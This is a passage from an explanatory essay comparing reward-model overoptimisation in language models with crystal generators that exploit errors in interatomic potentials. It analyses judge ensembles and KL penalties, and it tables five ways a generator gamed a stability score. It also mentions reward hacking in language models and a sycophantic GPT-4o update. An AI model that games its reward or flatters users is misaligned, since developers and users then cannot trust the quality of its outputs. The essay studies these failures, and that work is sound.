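in expectation, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here v limits how widely the average error can vary, and the proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. If v falls in proportion to the effective number of judges, four judges worth 1.5 lower this limit by 18%, while four independent judges would halve it. The result does not cover reinforcement learning in general, because training can move the policy towards answers on which the errors follow a different distribution.

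Another experiment tested ensembles of judges on school mathematics problems, where checking the final answer gives an exact true reward. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Averaging five judges instead of using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced the overstatement of quality, and this effect was much clearer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores selected significantly better answers than the plain average.

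Even so, the five-judge average selected a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. This shows that a lot of error can remain after averaging, though the selection task was unusually hard because the small model solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

Reliable outside measures are hard to find for open-ended prompts. When Afrin and Shihab compared two additional judges as possible references, the judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer could reach different conclusions about an ensemble depending on which reference they chose.

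Disagreement also may not show which answers need labels. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which language reward models trained on examples chosen by ensemble disagreement did no better than those trained on randomly chosen examples. Envelope sampling doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can select an answer that every available judge overrates.

Potentials in an ensemble trained on the same data with the same architecture can also share errors, such as predicting too little repulsion between atoms at close range. If they all predict the same wrong energy there, a program that stops the simulation when they disagree will let it continue. Chemists can check for shared errors by running DFT on a few structures where the ensemble agrees. Finding errors in DFT itself requires a more accurate quantum method or a laboratory measurement.

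### Remedies without a counterpart

Labelling the optimiser's outputs and using ensembles work in much the same way in both fields. Broad pre-training of interatomic potentials also has a counterpart in reward models, most of which already start from a pretrained language model. Other remedies depend on knowledge that only one field has.

Reward models have no equivalent of energy conservation, because no such law governs the quality of answers. The closest mathematical analogue is consistency between comparisons. A judge that compares answers in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, much as directly predicted forces can do net work around a closed loop. Giving every answer a single score rules out such cycles, but it does not prevent overoptimisation, and people's preferences may not be consistent.

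Physics-informed pre-training relies on the rule that atoms repel at very short distances, which holds for all arrangements of atoms, including those nobody has sampled. Exact checks of mathematical answers offer similar certainty for some prompts, but there is no comparable rule for most open-ended answers. Penalising length, for instance, would also penalise good long answers.

StABlE would be difficult to transfer to reward models because it needs the averages that a correct simulation should produce. A reference simulation can supply these for a potential, but for a reward model they would have to come from the ideal policy, which nobody has. A developer could still use a property whose correct value is obvious, such as the rate of invented vital signs in clinical notes, which should be zero.

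Interatomic potentials have no good counterpart to the KL penalty. A developer who distrusts a reward model can strengthen the penalty and accept a smaller improvement. The corresponding change in a simulation would be to raise the temperature, which weakens the effect of energy errors on the sampled distribution, but a chemist who wants to know how water behaves at 300 K cannot learn this from a simulation at 600 K.

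## Interatomic potentials used as reward models

In materials design, some researchers also use potentials to score the crystals proposed by a generator they are training. The generator is then a policy with the potential as its reward model, so it can exploit the potential's errors just as a language model exploits those of its reward model.

### A potential in place of a human judge

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, modelled their method on RLHF. Their generator, CrystalFormer, is built like a language model and generates a crystal as a sequence of symbols for its symmetry, elements, atomic positions and the dimensions of its repeating cell. DFT replaces human preferences as the standard of quality. Because DFT is too slow to score every sample during training, they use a pretrained potential, Orb-v2, instead.

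The score is the energy above the convex hull:

E_hull(x) = (energy per atom of x) − (lowest energy per atom of any mixture of known crystals with the same overall composition)

For example, the competing phases for a lithium oxide are other lithium oxides, lithium metal and oxygen, mixed in any proportions that give the same overall composition. If E_hull is positive, the crystal could release energy by separating into competing phases. Cao and Wang count a crystal as stable if E_hull is below 0.1 eV/atom.

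The reward is −E_hull, with a KL penalty of weight τ for moving away from the pretrained generator, so the optimal policy is the pretrained distribution reweighted by exp(−E_hull/τ). Cao and Wang set τ to 0.1, so an error of 0.1 eV/atom distorts a crystal's probability as much as an error of one kT does in a simulation. In a simulation, the distortion from a given error per atom grows with the number of atoms, but here it does not, because the reward uses the energy per atom.

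Training the generator on rewards from Orb-v2 raised the share of stable crystals from 44.7% to 73.4%, in samples of 1,000. Relaxing the original generator's crystals raised it only to 57.8%. The share that were stable, different from one another and absent from the training data rose from 15.3% to 21.6%. But these scores also came from Orb-v2, so they show only that the learned reward rose, as it does during overoptimisation.

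Cao and Wang used DFT only in a second experiment, where the reward came from two other models that predict electrical properties. They used Orb-v2 just to filter out unstable crystals, then checked the 50 with the highest predicted rewards using DFT. They list 26 materials that met the stability threshold under DFT. All but two were already in the generator's training data, which came from a database also used to train Orb-v2. The check is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar crystals, and it did not directly test a generator trained with Orb-v2 as the reward. Cao and Wang acknowledge noticeable discrepancies between the predictions and DFT, and warn that a faulty reward could favour structures that fail in the laboratory or even under DFT.

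### Five ways to exploit a stability score

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) document such failures in detail in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. Their generator, OMatG, starts from random positions with the elements hidden. It moves the atoms in small steps and chooses each atom's element in a single draw. They used reinforcement learning to train the choice of elements directly. Earlier reinforcement learning on generators of this kind had mostly frozen that choice or influenced it indirectly.

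The program generates 16 crystals from the same starting noise, relaxes each one with a pretrained potential called UMA, and computes its reward. Each crystal then receives an advantage,

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and training makes the choices behind a crystal more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Prakash and colleagues needed several versions of the reward, because the generator kept finding ways to score well without producing better materials.

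| Reward | What the generator learned to produce | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Little movement during relaxation | structures that barely moved but had implausible energies | reward low energy instead |
| Low formation energy | strongly bound fluorides, far above the hull | use E_hull |
| Low E_hull, without a limit | lithium–oxygen compounds that appeared to lie far below the hull | give no extra reward below zero |
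| E_hull limited at zero, plus a term for geometry | oxygen and fluorine compounds with few known competitors | withhold the reward where competitors are few |
| Improved reward, withheld where competitors are few | single elements in new packings | penalise single-element crystals |

The first two failures came from rewarding the wrong quantity, and a perfectly accurate potential would not have prevented them. Formation energy is the energy of a crystal relative to its pure elements, so a crystal can have a low formation energy and still be unstable relative to competing phases. During training on formation energy, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the median E_hull ended at 1.08 eV/atom.

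The next two failures came from gaps in the list of known crystals. Adding a crystal to the list can lower the hull but never raise it, so a missing competitor can only make a structure look more stable than it is. A generator optimised for low E_hull will therefore tend towards compositions that few people have studied.

The remedy for the fourth failure caused the last one. When a crystal had fewer than 12 known competitors on or very near the hull, the program set its advantage to zero. The generator drifted towards these crystals because they were never penalised, while below-average crystals with more competitors were. Their share rose from 19% to 58%, almost entirely because of crystals made of a single element. Magnesium in a new packing, for example, has an energy close to that of ordinary magnesium and matches no structure on record, so the benchmark counted it as a new material.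 Single-element crystals made up 53.5% of the apparent discoveries. The same training also produced them in a second generator that previously had none among its apparent discoveries.

In the fourth case, fluorine's share of held-out samples rose from 12% to 60% despite a KL penalty. Prakash and colleagues conclude that protection should be built into the reward itself. However, they report only one penalty strength for that test, and their final training run used a penalty ten times as strong on the choice of elements. The result shows that a weak penalty can fail, as the worked example with rare bad answers predicts.

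### Which errors belonged to the potential

Prakash and colleagues ran DFT on 90 structures to separate errors in the potential from gaps in the list of competitors. They got usable results for 88 structures and reported those with at least 12 competitors separately from those with fewer. The table shows how many structures UMA and DFT placed on the same side of the 0.1 eV/atom threshold.

| Structures | Agreement | Mean difference in E_hull (eV/atom) |
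|---|---|---|
| Pretrained generator, 12 or more competitors | 3 of 4 | 0.005 |
| Earlier trained versions, 12 or more competitors | 40 of 41 | 0.012 |
| Final version, 12 or more competitors | 20 of 22 | 0.026 |
| All trained versions, fewer than 12 competitors | 19 of 21 | 0.020 |

UMA's energies were thus about as accurate for structures with few competitors as for those with many. A second potential, MatterSim, also gave similar energies for structures from the fourth failure. DFT energies for two of the oxygen–fluorine compounds were within 0.015 eV/atom of UMA's, and DFT and UMA agreed on six of the seven single elements. But agreement with DFT cannot show that a structure with few competitors is stable, because the DFT hull is missing the same crystals. UMA's energies for these structures were mostly accurate, and the error was in the reward, which counted them as discoveries.

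The lithium–oxygen case is less clear. In their main text, Prakash and colleagues blame both the potential and the missing competitors, but in their appendix they blame only the missing competitors. None of the 88 structures is a lithium–oxygen compound, so the DFT results cannot show how much the potential contributed.

There is weak evidence that training favoured structures whose energies the potential underestimates, as a generator trained to produce structures with low predicted energies would tend to do. The mean difference was largest for the final version, and where there were many competitors, DFT energies were on average 0.010 eV/atom higher than UMA's. But the comparison includes only four structures from the pretrained generator, and one cobalt–holmium crystal accounts for about a third of the final version's average difference. Differences in DFT settings may also contribute,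 since one of the largest disagreements involves ytterbium, which databases treat differently.

The final reward also penalised any structure more than 0.1 eV/atom below the hull, because a value that low indicates a failure of the potential. The DFT results therefore do not show how often a generator would find severe errors without this penalty.

### Which gains survived

With all the protections in place, the share of generated crystals that were metastable, unique and novel rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. The benchmark counts a crystal as metastable if two of three potentials predict an E_hull of no more than 0.1 eV/atom. UMA is one of the three, so the benchmark is only partly independent of the reward. The reward also included terms for uniqueness and novelty, which the benchmark measures. Without those terms, the share still rose to 39.3%, an increase about 80% as large.

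The improvement holds among crystals with at least 12 competitors, where the share rose from about 10.5% to 34.8%. DFT and UMA results agreed for 20 of the 22 such structures checked from the final version, though with so few structures the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 71%.

Training produced many more crystals near the hull, but the share of generated structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%. The number of new crystals that met the benchmark's stricter test of stability hardly changed, at 8 of 2,500 before training and 7 after.

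Best-of-n selection did worse than no selection. Prakash and colleagues took the 2,500 highest-scoring of 47,795 structures from the pretrained generator, and only 7.7% were metastable, unique and novel, mostly because the selection picked known crystals. Training only the positions and the cell, with the elements fixed, gave 9.8%. But both comparisons used stability alone as the reward, so they exaggerate the benefit of training the choice of elements.

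The reward also worked in another generator, Chemeleon2, where it raised the share from 36.6% to 43.7%. Chemeleon2's own reward was less successful in OMatG, where the share was only 18.6% and single elements made up 4.1% of the apparent discoveries, compared with 1.0% in Chemeleon2. Chemeleon2 rarely produces single elements, so the gap in its reward had done little harm there. As with the reward models that Shang and colleagues tested, the effect of a flaw depends on which policy is trained. Each exchange of rewards was tested with only one training run.

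### Searching for false minima

Prakash and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments as evidence that reward hacking grows with optimisation. Neither they nor Cao and Wang compare reward hacking with the collapse of molecular dynamics simulations, so that comparison is an inference from two separate literatures. A sampler or structure search that exploits a potential's false low-energy regions would link the two more closely. Tzivrailis and colleagues' ethanol simulations reached such regions, but some apparent examples of this exploitation are something different.

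*Adjoint Sampling* (2025) trains a generator to produce the stable shapes of a given molecule, using the energy predicted by eSEN and no example structures. In one version, the generator can place each atom anywhere. This version includes a penalty for incorrect bond lengths, because the atoms might otherwise settle into a low-energy arrangement with different bonds. The same atoms can form another molecule that has low energy, so such a result need not be an error in eSEN. As with formation energy, the score omits part of what the user wants, in this case that the molecule keeps its bonds. A second version only rotates parts of the molecule around bonds, so it cannot break them and needs no penalty.

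Chemists can also search deliberately for false minima called "holes", regions where a potential predicts an energy far below that of the molecule's true minimum. The review *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry* (2022) attributes holes to a lack of training data and describes how diffusion Monte Carlo can find them. This method, normally used to calculate a molecule's lowest quantum energy, moves many copies of the molecule at random. Copies with low predicted energy multiply and those with high predicted energy disappear, so copies soon accumulate in a hole. Giving the atoms artificially small masses makes the random moves larger and the search faster.

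*Assessing PIP and sGDML Potential Energy Surfaces for H3O2-* (2024) applied this test to two potentials for a water molecule bound to a hydroxide ion and found no holes in either. It used five runs per potential, each with 20,000 copies and 30,000 steps. For a system of five atoms, this is strong evidence that there are no holes, but a search of the same size would cover far less of a large molecule's possible arrangements.

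### Checking a structure and checking an answer

A researcher who suspects that a generator has exploited a potential can run DFT on the structure. The calculation doesn't depend on the potential, and other researchers can repeat it with the same settings. Before running any calculations, Prakash and colleagues wrote down how they would sample structures, which limited their freedom to choose favourable cases.

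DFT still requires judgement. Two of the 90 calculations failed, both on structures containing gadolinium. Prakash and colleagues also had to decide whether to apply a standard set of energy corrections. Applying them to the new structures alone would have shifted the energies of those containing oxygen or fluorine by 0.3 to 0.5 eV/atom, many times UMA's average error. They applied them to neither the new structures nor the references because they could not verify whether the reference energies already included them.

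Some researchers avoid using a potential. *CrystalGym* (2025), a test environment for reinforcement learning, computes its rewards with DFT and treats the results as the best available measure. This removes the potential's errors but leaves those of DFT. DFT also takes so much computation that the environment does not relax each crystal's geometry. Its developers want to add potentials to speed up relaxation, which would bring back a learned model that a generator could exploit.

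Developers have no equivalent of DFT for checking a suspect answer from a language model unless a program can verify it, as with some mathematical problems. For most open-ended answers, they have to ask a person, who may make the same error as the reward model. Asking more people does not remove an error they share, so a larger user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have strengthened the case for releasing it.
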